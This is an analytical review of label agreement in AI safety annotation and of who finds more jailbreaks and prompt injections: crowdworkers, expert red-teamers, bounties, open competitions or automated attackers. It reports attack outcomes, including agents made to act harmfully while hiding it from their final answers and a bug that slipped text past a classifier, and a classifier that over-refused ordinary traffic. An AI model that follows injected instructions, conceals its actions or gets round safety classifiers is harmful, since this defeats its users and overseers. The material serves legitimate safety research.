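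Raw agreement, without any correction for chance, looks high whenever one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 chatbot answers. Each calls 90 safe and 10 harmful, and they agree on 84. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both "harmful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance alone would therefore give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two annotators, is

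κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

The low kappa is fair because, with these totals, agreeing on 84 answers means the annotators had only two flagged answers in common. Each flagged eight more that the other called safe. If each had called half the answers safe, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

Fleiss's kappa measures the same thing for three or more annotators. For each item, researchers calculate the share of annotator pairs that agree. If two of three annotators label an answer harmful and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees. Researchers average this share over all items, then correct for the agreement expected by chance, based on how common each label is overall.

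Neither kappa in its basic form distinguishes small disagreements from large ones. On a five-point scale, 4 against 5 counts as much as 1 against 5. Krippendorff's alpha can give larger gaps more weight, and it also allows for items that some annotators skipped:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

By a common rule of thumb, an alpha of 0.80 is good, and data with an alpha below 0.67 are too unreliable to support conclusions. Alpha can fall below zero, sometimes only because one annotator is stricter than another. If one rates every answer 4 and the other rates every answer 2, they never agree. Two ratings drawn at random from the combined set would match about half the time, so their alpha is about −1.

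### Published figures

How a team words its question affects agreement. In a *Safe RLHF* (2023) experiment, crowdworkers comparing pairs of answers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness choices and 66.5% of safety choices when they judged the two separately, but on 61.7% when they made one overall choice. An overall choice forces each person to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and people weigh that differently. Sparrow's narrow rules had a similar advantage over a general question about harm.

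The table puts these results next to those of earlier projects.

| Project | Whose labels | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Screened annotators | Better answer | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened annotators | Better answer | 77.3% |
| Summarization project, 2020 | Researchers | Better summary | 73% |
| Anthropic | Researchers and crowdworkers | More helpful or less harmful answer | About 63% |
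| Safe RLHF | Crowdworkers | Safer answer | 66.5% |
| Safe RLHF | Crowdworkers | Better answer overall | 61.7% |
| Anthropic's attacks | The attacker and three reviewers | Success from 0 to 4 | Fleiss's kappa 0.32 |
| Anthropic's attacks | Three reviewers | Success, yes or no | Fleiss's kappa 0.55 |
| Redwood | Two annotators | Injury in an ordinary story | 99.6% |
| Redwood | Two annotators | Injury in an attack | 89.8% |

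These numbers are not a fair way to rank the projects, because some of the tasks were much easier than others. Ouyang and colleagues had InstructGPT's annotators rank four to nine answers at a time, so their comparisons include the best answer against the worst, which is usually an easy choice. Anthropic's crowdworkers saw only two answers, often from the same model.

The Anthropic comparison also involves two groups, researchers and crowdworkers, who may have had different ideas of what "harmful" meant, especially as nobody had defined it for the crowdworkers. The low figure is still a little surprising, because Bai and colleagues took the 320 comparisons from a dataset that left out every pair for which the crowdworker had expressed only the weakest preference. The crowdworker had therefore seen a real difference in each remaining pair.

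For the attacks, much of the gap between 0.32 and 0.55 comes from the five-point scale. Reviewers who broadly agreed that an attack had worked could still rate it 3 and 4, which counts as a disagreement. Merging the ratings into "yes" and "no" raised kappa to 0.49, and leaving out the attackers' ratings of their own work raised it to 0.55. Even at 0.55, there is still considerable disagreement about what counts as a successful attack, so a success rate based on one person's ratings may depend a good deal on who that person is.

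Redwood's annotators agreed on 99.6% of ordinary stories, only 2.4% of which contained an injury. If both annotators flagged injuries at about that rate, chance agreement would be 95.3% and kappa about 0.92, which is excellent, so the 99.6% would not share the weakness of the invented example. On the attacks, kappa would be between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on how many of them really described an injury. That share is uncertain because Ziegler and colleagues counted 351 disagreements, which at a disagreement rate of 10.2% implies about 3,440 attacks, more than twice as many as the final test contained. Kappa is still clearly lower than for ordinary stories, as one would expect with so many borderline attacks.

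### From agreement to an error rate

With some strong assumptions, a team can turn an agreement figure into an estimate of label noise. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and two annotators each get it wrong with probability e, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives

e = [1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2

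For InstructGPT's 72.6%, e is about 16%. Even a perfect reward model would then match a single annotator's labels only about 84% of the time, because the annotator would be wrong in the other cases. If three annotators label each pair, the majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

(1 − e)³ + 3e(1 − e)² ≈ 93%

Because of this ceiling, a reward model can be more accurate than its score suggests. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the annotators they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, but some of the mismatches would be the annotators' mistakes. If the models' errors were independent of the annotators', the models would pick the right answer about 83% of the time, almost as often as a single annotator.

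A reward model can be more accurate than the individual annotators it learned from, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of labels. Bai and colleagues tested one on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It scored the intended answer higher 86% of the time, while people averaged 75% on the same set in another team's test.

Mistakes that annotators share don't cancel out. The reward model was confidently wrong on three of those comparisons, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance. Anthropic hadn't expected its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with links that did not work. Collecting more labels from the same people would only have made this error more consistent.

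The formula also assumes that everyone is equally accurate, which is a particular problem for Anthropic's 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. Agreement would be 63% if each group was wrong about 24% of the time, or if the researchers were always right and the crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time. We can't tell from agreement alone which is closer to the truth.

The assumption that every pair is equally difficult probably matters most. Annotators might instead always get clear pairs right and effectively guess at random on the rest because they are so close. Two random guesses agree half the time, so if about 55% of the pairs were this close, overall agreement would again be 72.6%, but the consequences would be very different.

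| | Same error rate on every pair | Clear pairs and coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible match with single labels | 84% | 73% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 93% | 73% |
| InstructGPT's reward models (72.4%) | Room for improvement | Already at the limit |

Paying for two more labels per pair removes more than half of the errors in the first case but doesn't help in the second. Real data surely lie in between, and a team can estimate where by collecting many labels for a small sample of pairs. If the majorities grow clearer as labels are added, the disagreements were mostly slips, whereas if the votes stay near 50–50, the pairs were close.

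Labels from the same annotator can't always be treated as independent either. A ranking of nine answers produces 36 comparisons, so an annotator who misunderstands the prompt can get dozens of labels wrong at once. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled such comparisons into one dataset as if they were independent. They got better results when they kept all the comparisons for a prompt together in training.

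### What noise does to a reward model

Random mistakes shrink the differences between scores more than they change the order. If 99% of careful annotators would choose answer B from a pair, but annotators pick the wrong answer by accident 16% of the time, about 83% of the labels favor B. Under the formula that links scores to choices, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 4.6 to 1.6, but B remains ahead.

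Random label errors mainly increase the number of labels a team needs. To detect a slight preference as reliably as with perfect annotators, a team needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, where e is the error rate. That is 2.2 times as many at InstructGPT's estimated error rate and 3.8 times as many at the rate implied by 63% agreement. A team that can buy labels cheaply can afford this, but more labels don't correct errors that lean in one direction, such as a habit of overlooking subtle threats.

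To test the effect of label noise directly, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on about 8,700 comparisons in which annotators had marked how much better one answer was, on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. They then replaced some of the labels with random ones and trained again. The table gives scores on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, where guessing would give 0.5. The second column is an estimate based on the three-in-seven chance that a random label on this scale favors the wrong answer.

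| Labels replaced | Labels now favoring the wrong answer | Safety | Reasoning | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.897 | 0.804 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.885 | 0.722 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.878 | 0.619 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.743 | 0.724 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.480 | 0.668 | 0.532 |

The safety score hardly changed when half of the labels were random. That amount of noise is comparable to the 16% estimated for InstructGPT, although it was added to any mistakes already in the original labels. On a second benchmark, the safety score also changed little, falling from 0.873 to 0.826. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal than other preferences.

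That is plausible for the comparisons in such benchmarks, but the result supports using noisy safety labels less than it first appears to. The training data were general preferences, and only the test concerned safety. The reward models also started from a language model that could already follow instructions. It may have needed only a little feedback to tell a refusal from a harmful answer, and might need much cleaner labels to learn a new distinction. The individual scores are also rather unstable. The reasoning score rose when the share of random labels increased from 50% to 75%, which can't be a benefit of noise.

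Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels up or down by one point to imitate annotators who exaggerate or understate their preferences. Doing this to every label left the average score at 0.846, partly because a one-point shift can turn "slightly better" into "equal" but cannot reverse a preference. Teams can therefore worry less about differences in how annotators use a scale, at least when training on comparisons.

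Other evidence is less reassuring. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) flipped some training labels in three datasets, including the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared ordinary training with a method that ignores a label when it contradicts those of similar answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward model explained 64% of the variation in the true labels with ordinary training and 77% with the new method. When they used the reward models to train a chatbot, the new method raised its safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on one test of harmful requests and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another. The gains are modest, and it is hard to say how much damage the noise did because there was no chatbot trained on clean labels for comparison.

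Studies by other teams also conflict on how much noise matters. Afsharrad and colleagues cite a 2025 theoretical result by Im and Li that moderate noise need not prevent learning if the data are well structured. A 2026 study of psychiatrists cites simulations in which even a little random noise badly degraded reward models. The effect probably depends on how close the answers are and how much the model already knows. A team can test how much noise its own project tolerates by deliberately corrupting some of its labels, as these researchers did, and measuring the effect.

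Pan and colleagues also used an automatic tool to estimate how much noise public datasets contain. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and 39% of those in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, far above the 15% of training pairs that an AI judge at Google faulted. The 39% is probably a poor estimate of how often Anthropic's crowdworkers were wrong, because the tool seems to have examined each answer separately. It processed 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs. Anthropic's labels only record which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful. When both answers are bad, the label on the better one can be correct, but a tool that examined that answer alone would still flag it.

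### When disagreement is more than error

A method that discards labels because they contradict the labels of similar answers treats a careless annotator the same as one who sees something the others missed. Researchers have argued for years about whether to treat disagreement between annotators as noise.

The DICES dataset has enough labels per item to help separate random mistakes from other causes of disagreement. It contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, and 123 annotators rated every one. If each annotator independently made mistakes 16% of the time, about 20 would mislabel a typical conversation, and very rarely more than 30. When 50 of the 123 dissent, random mistakes cannot be the reason. Those 50 could still be wrong if they misunderstood the task in the same way.

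Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to work out why the annotators differed. They distinguished three causes: mistakes in doing the task, ambiguous instructions, and differences in values. First they listed things that might matter for safety, such as a false claim or a chatbot that changes the subject, and had a language model mark which ones each conversation contained. They then fitted a separate set of short rules to predict when each annotator would say "unsafe". Finally, they looked for rules that did not appear when they fitted rules to safety experts' labels in the same way.

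They found all three causes. Some annotators marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded well. This was a mistake, because the instructions asked only about the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called these responses safe, but the instructions didn't make clear whether they were, and the annotators' objections were reasonable.

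Comparing groups of annotators provided the evidence for differences in values. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older annotators to call this unsafe. In another, college-educated annotators objected to a chatbot that seemed to recommend tea for a cough, while those with less education did not. A majority vote would erase some of these judgements, especially those of smaller groups.

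These examples are less convincing as evidence about values. Two groups may both dislike misinformation but read "safe" differently, in which case clearer instructions would help. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear instructions and differing values are hard to separate, since clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. They don't claim that age or education caused the differences. In one useful test of their method, they instructed a language model to ignore weapons in one set of labels and drugs in another, and the fitted rules correctly identified which topic had been ignored in each set. The method is harder to check on people, because nobody knows their real reasons.

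### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Hiring experts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health problems. They practiced together and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session, then rated each answer on eight five-point scales.

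The psychiatrists still agreed poorly. Reliability, measured as the share of variation in the ratings that reflected real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales. Many researchers consider 0.40 the minimum. The psychiatrists' ratings differed by an average of 0.60 points for answers on suicide and 0.46 for answers on attention disorders. Answers that might reinforce hallucinations caused about as much disagreement as those on suicide.

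Agreement was worst on whether the chatbot made its limits clear, with an alpha of −0.203. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. According to the interviews, the stricter psychiatrist gave high ratings only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the chatbot did not claim to be a therapist and suggested seeing one. Averaging a 2 and a 4 would give a 3, which represents neither view. The negative alpha mostly reflects this difference in strictness, not opposite rankings of the answers, because the other measure of reliability was slightly positive.

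Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict between clinical philosophies that better measurement cannot resolve. That seems too pessimistic for this scale. The instructions could have included one more sentence on whether a chatbot must identify itself as an AI. Writing it would mean choosing between two defensible standards, but all three psychiatrists could then have applied the same one. A sentence on how directive a chatbot should be with someone who is suicidal would be much harder to write, because that depends on how much risk a clinician is willing to accept.

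Reliability may also have been low partly because the answers were similar. The paper describes the harm scales in two opposite ways, once with 5 as the best rating and once with higher numbers meaning more harm. The stricter psychiatrist averaged more than 4.7 on both scales. If 5 was best, nearly all the answers were rated close to the top, so there was little real variation for the psychiatrists to agree about. A study of three psychiatrists can show that experts differ in these ways, which was its aim, but not how common each view is.

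### When annotators have no settled opinion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often don't know what they think, though all these explanations assume that they do. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and form many opinions only when asked. Training algorithms treat these answers like any other label.

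Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for cases in which the same person had rated the same or very similar text more than once. In PRISM, one annotator saw a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful requests were, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a paraphrase of it.

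These are extreme cases. In PRISM, the same annotator's scores for near-identical text were within 15 points of each other about 80% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of 44 inconsistent cases to the annotator having no real preference, but they had selected those 44 for being inconsistent, so the result can't show how common such labels are. PluriHarms provides a more useful estimate, although it comes from only three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings. About 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

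The inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms also rated requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of the requests. If the researchers are right, unstable labels make a dataset more permissive as well as noisier. But the pattern may have a simpler explanation, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. Removing the inconsistent annotators may then just remove the moderate ones.

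Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they remained among annotators who passed attention checks. They also argue that a label with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording, so a more elaborate statistical model of the noise may not be enough. They concede that nobody has yet shown that removing unstable labels produces a better reward model. Until someone does, their argument is a good reason to test annotators' consistency but a weak reason to discard labels.

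The way a task begins can also change how much people disagree. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. Some first had a short conversation with an AI system about their own experience of the subject. They rated the posts as more harmful than the others did (3.12 against 2.78 on a five-point scale) and agreed with one another less (an alpha of 0.066 against 0.111).

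A high alpha was never possible, because the researchers deliberately wrote posts that people with different backgrounds would read differently. The usual rule of thumb, by which both groups' labels would be worthless, doesn't allow for this. The conversation may have brought relevant knowledge to mind or hinted that the researchers expected people to find harm, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. In either case, low agreement on sensitive subjects partly reflects how a team prepared its annotators.

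### Finding out which kind of disagreement a dataset has

A team can learn a lot by having several people label the same items and having some of them relabel the items later.

| Source of disagreement | What the repeated labels look like | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Scattered mistakes and a clear majority | More labels per item |
| A misunderstood task | The same people differ from the rest on one kind of item | Retrain them and relabel those items |
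| An unclear rule | Annotators consistently apply different readings | Rewrite the rule |
| Different values | The split remains after the rule is clear | Keep the separate labels and say whose the model will follow |
| No settled opinion | The same person gives a different answer later | Allow ties or leave the item out |

Having ten annotators label 30 items twice takes 600 labels, a small addition to a dataset the size of Anthropic's. Repeat labeling won't detect an annotator who consistently misreads a term, such as one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researchers meant "supportive". Only a written explanation or a conversation is likely to reveal that.

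Teams also handle close calls differently. Nakano and colleagues let WebGPT's annotators call two answers equally good, and trained the reward model to give each a 50% chance of being preferred. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences, which is simple and removes many near-random labels. For safety data, though, recording ties seems better, because a reward model trained only on clear preferences may give very different scores to two answers that annotators could hardly tell apart.

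## Who finds more failures: crowdworkers, experts, open competitions or machines?

A research team that needs attacks on a model can pay crowdworkers, hire experienced attackers, offer a bounty, hold an open competition or use software. Until 2025, people generally found more failures than software did, at least when many people attacked the same target. By July 2026, OpenAI had a model that did far better than the company's human red-teamers. Nobody seems to have tried all of these sources on one model under the same rules, and the published success rates often measure different things.

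Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. A prompt injection targets an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read and hopes the agent follows them.

### Scale AI's experienced attackers

In 2024, people had a clear lead over automated attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared a team of experienced red-teamers at Scale AI with six automated attacks. Most of the team had tested at least three leading language models before their release. The team tried to get 240 kinds of harmful behavior from four versions of a small Llama model, each with a different defense. Up to three people attempted each task separately, and each had 30 minutes. Human reviewers and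 then a language model checked the successes.

On three of the defenses, people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, Cygnet, people succeeded at 70.4% of the tasks, while its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. Automated tests can therefore rank defenses in the wrong order, since Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than one of the other defenses but was easier for people to break.

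But the automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, whereas people could keep talking to the model. About 92% of the human successes took more than one message. The difference in success rates may therefore be due as much to longer conversations as to the use of people, and Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing them. The software had an advantage too, since two of the automated attacks could use the model's internal workings, which the red-teamers never saw.

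The same team attacked a model that researchers had trained to forget hazardous biology. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to finish in 30 minutes, so Scale AI removed the time limit. They spent 240 hours on 43 questions. They still beat the combined automated attacks by about 26 points, but succeeded less often than in the main experiment. This may be because they lacked the subject knowledge to ask the right things, or because the model had lost some of the information.

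### Anthropic's bounty for a universal jailbreak

Anthropic set a harder goal when it tested its constitutional classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field. The questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

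Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs, to invite 405 of 800 applicants. They included academics, contractors with red-teaming experience and motivated newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic described the system to them, gave them ten questions, and paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method got the model to answer. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards.

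None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. No report contained more than five answers that were about as detailed as the unprotected model's. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour, the same as it had paid its Upwork workers in the earlier project. But the bounty money went only to people who got some answers, so many participants presumably earned little or nothing.

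The result is strong evidence about a prototype that nobody would have wanted to use, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. Participants also had little reason to look for fuller answers once they had reached half the required detail. Many of the best reports exploited the scoring, for example by getting long answers that scored points without being especially useful. One report seemed to answer everything, but only because a bug let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Finding the bug was still worthwhile, because a real attacker would have used it.

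If every hour of work had the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, finding none in 4,720 hours would let Anthropic be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one per 1,600 hours (3/4,720). Later results show that such a figure carries over poorly to other versions and other attackers. According to UNU's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, a summary of Anthropic's next project, testers needed an average of 27 hours to find a universal jailbreak for the older type of classifier and 100 hours for a newer one. The older system in that comparison was probably less strict than the prototype, and the testers may have been better.

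*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in a testing program of more than 1,700 hours. This is more useful than the 2025 result, despite the shorter testing, because the new system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

### Gray Swan's open competitions

Gray Swan lets anyone attack AI agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in March and April 2025, which the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a shorter one, in which participants had to both make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer.

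| | 2025 competition | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | $2.77 | $4.63 |

The similarity between the overall success rates is a coincidence, since the models, the tasks and the definition of success all changed. Comparisons within the 2026 competition are more informative, because Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, and between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate for every model, so a longer competition would almost certainly have found more.

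The attacks differed greatly in how well they transferred between models. Dziemian and colleagues took a selection of attacks that had succeeded on one model and tried them on others. The 44 that had succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Those that had succeeded on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. For training or testing a strong model, a few dozen attacks that work on such models may be more useful than thousands that work only on weaker ones.

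A few participants produced the most reusable attacks. One person made 63 successful attacks with a single template, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each produced every attack in another widely reusable group. Open entry is a good way to find such people, because a team would have trouble identifying them in advance.

According to NIST, the US standards agency, its AI center helped analyze the competition data. Gray Swan has since run the competition regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026, and then in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bounty with large prizes for prompt injections against agents as customers use them, which should be a more realistic test than one with simulated tools.

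### People and software on the same targets

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. They raised the rate above 90% for most of the defenses by adapting their attacks to each one. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. In 29 of the scenarios, they could compare the participants with an automated search, which used a language model to keep revising its attacks and had up to 800 tries per scenario.

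At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison strongly favors the people, because up to 500 of them tried a given scenario and the search ran only once. If 200 people each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%. The search would also have done better with more runs. If three independent runs each had a 69% chance, at least one would succeed 97% of the time, although repeated runs would probably still fail often in the hard scenarios.

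Comparing the search with individuals is fairer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Even this comparison is rough, since people put much more effort into some scenarios than others.

People who automate their attacks seem to succeed more often, according to data from Crucible, a free website for practicing attacks on AI. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 tasks, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. People who used automation on a task solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who worked only by hand.

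But the researchers had to guess who was using automation, partly from the number of attempts. They initially labeled any session with ten or fewer attempts as manual and any with more than 1,000 as automated. The automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts and the manual ones eight, so the comparison is partly between people who persisted and people who gave up. Participants who could write a program to attack a chatbot may also have been more skilled. On the other hand, people had little reason to automate a task they could solve by hand in a few minutes, so they probably used automation more on hard tasks, which would lower its success rate.

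"Automation" also included people who combined manual and automated methods. They accounted for 187 of the 347 cases and succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for automation alone. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with ideas and use software to try out variations. That's sensible, but these figures don't show that the combination works best. Many people may have turned to software only after getting stuck.

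The strongest result for machines so far came in July 2026 from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models while those models learned to resist. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defending models for resisting them while still finishing their tasks, so the defenders could not earn rewards by refusing everything. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that training on GPT-Red's attacks cut the failure rate on direct prompt injections to a sixth of that of OpenAI's best model from four months earlier.

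A gap of 71 points is too large to dismiss, but it does not mean that GPT-Red is about six times as good as a person, because GPT-Red tries repeatedly and adjusts each attack to the target's response. A person with less time and fewer attempts would solve fewer scenarios even if each attempt were just as good. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red specifically for this work, whereas Nasr and colleagues used a general-purpose model in their search. This difference in training may explain much of the change since 2025.

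*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) provides similar evidence. It cites a test in which leading models, working alone, solved up to 61% of 70 red-teaming tasks. On the difficult tasks, they were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people.

### Will people fall further behind?

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, predicted that human attackers would become less effective as models improved. They had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. For each target, they fitted

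log[s / (1 − s)] = a + b × gap

where s is the attack success rate and the gap is how far the attacker's ability exceeds the target's, based on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The constants a and b differ between targets. Success falls gradually as a target catches up with its attacker, and then quickly once the target is ahead. A person's ability stays roughly fixed while models keep improving, so the formula predicts a steady decline for human red-teaming.

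Panfilov and colleagues used no human attackers in the experiment. They represented a person by a score of 89.8% on the test, a crude measure of the ability to manipulate a chatbot. In their data, scores in subjects such as psychology predicted attacking ability better than scores in science and engineering. Some early Llama models were much harder to attack than the formula predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. The forecast is plausible for a person typing messages unaided, but human attackers can also get help from the newest models.

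### The same data can give very different success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are meaningless because the rates count different things. The competitions and Crucible illustrate this problem.

| Data | Counting each attempt | Counting another way |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 2025 | 3.4% of attempts | 12.7% of user sessions |
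| Gray Swan, 2026 | 3.2% of chats | 12.8% of attacks submitted for judging |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2026 | 0.5% of chats | 35% of scenarios |
| Crucible | 2.0% of attempts | 49% of the tasks each person tried |

The number of tries can matter more than the quality of the attack. If one try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

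If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries will succeed at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one published study had scored its own method on the best of 392 answers and a rival method on a single answer, reporting success rates of 89% and 31%. They also sent unmodified harmful requests to an older Llama model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful, not far below the 88% that another study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods.

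Mistakes in judging distort the rates too. If an attack really succeeds with probability α, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

where t is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two models really fail half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If t and f are 90% and 30% for one model but 76% and 16% for the other, their measured rates will be 60% and 46%. Someone reading those figures would conclude that one model was safer, when only the judge's mistakes differed.

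False alarms distort results especially for strong models, because few attacks on them succeed. If the true success rate is 0.5%, a judge that wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes will roughly triple the measured rate. Human review of apparent successes is therefore worth paying for, even when software produces all the attacks.

### Who took part, and when

Even a well-defined success rate depends on who makes the attempts. On Crucible, the median user made 18 attempts, but one user made 37,698, about 18% of the total. About 41% of users never solved anything. Adding beginners would lower the success rate per attempt without making any model safer.

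People in open competitions also choose their targets. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, 9.3% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a filter, compared with 23.8% with one. A filter that only blocks suspicious text should not make a model easier to attack. The difference probably arose because participants had practiced on the unprotected version or because the better ones had spent more time on the protected version.

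The money and time spent on each attempt vary just as much. Anthropic paid crowdworkers about $1.50 per attack in its 2022 study, while one of Scale AI's experts could spend half an hour on a single task. Software can make hundreds of attempts in that time. People look better than software when measured by success per attempt, but worse when measured by success per hour. A developer worried about a real attacker should probably care most about the total time and money needed for a first success.

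Attack success rates also go out of date quickly. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reproduced several published attacks on agents, some with reported success rates above 50% on older models. On newer models, none of 40 attempts worked. The newer models are clearly better at resisting those attacks, but 40 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The experiment also used fixed versions of the attacks. Nasr and colleagues broke defenses with reported near-zero attack success rates against fixed attacks by adapting their attacks to the defenses.

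### Choosing a source of attacks

Crowdworkers are a reasonable choice for collecting many ordinary failures cheaply, especially for training data, but a poor one for showing that a system is secure. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers missed successful kinds of attack that its own staff already knew about.

Experienced contractors suit long conversations and tasks that need judgement, but a team should add subject experts if the harm is technical. A bounty is best for testing one nearly finished defense, because the developer can explain how it works and pay mainly for serious failures. Open competitions are better for comparing many models and finding unusually good attackers. One successful attack in a bounty or competition proves that a failure exists, but if no attack succeeds, there may still be failures that the participants didn't find.

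Software is now the best choice for running many tests and for repeating the same test after every model change. In their review for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer and colleagues found that automated attackers need detailed instructions about attack methods, but can work with almost any system. People are largely limited to simple interfaces, but can use judgement to turn a general situation into an attack. This makes people more useful at the start, when a team doesn't yet know what failures to look for.

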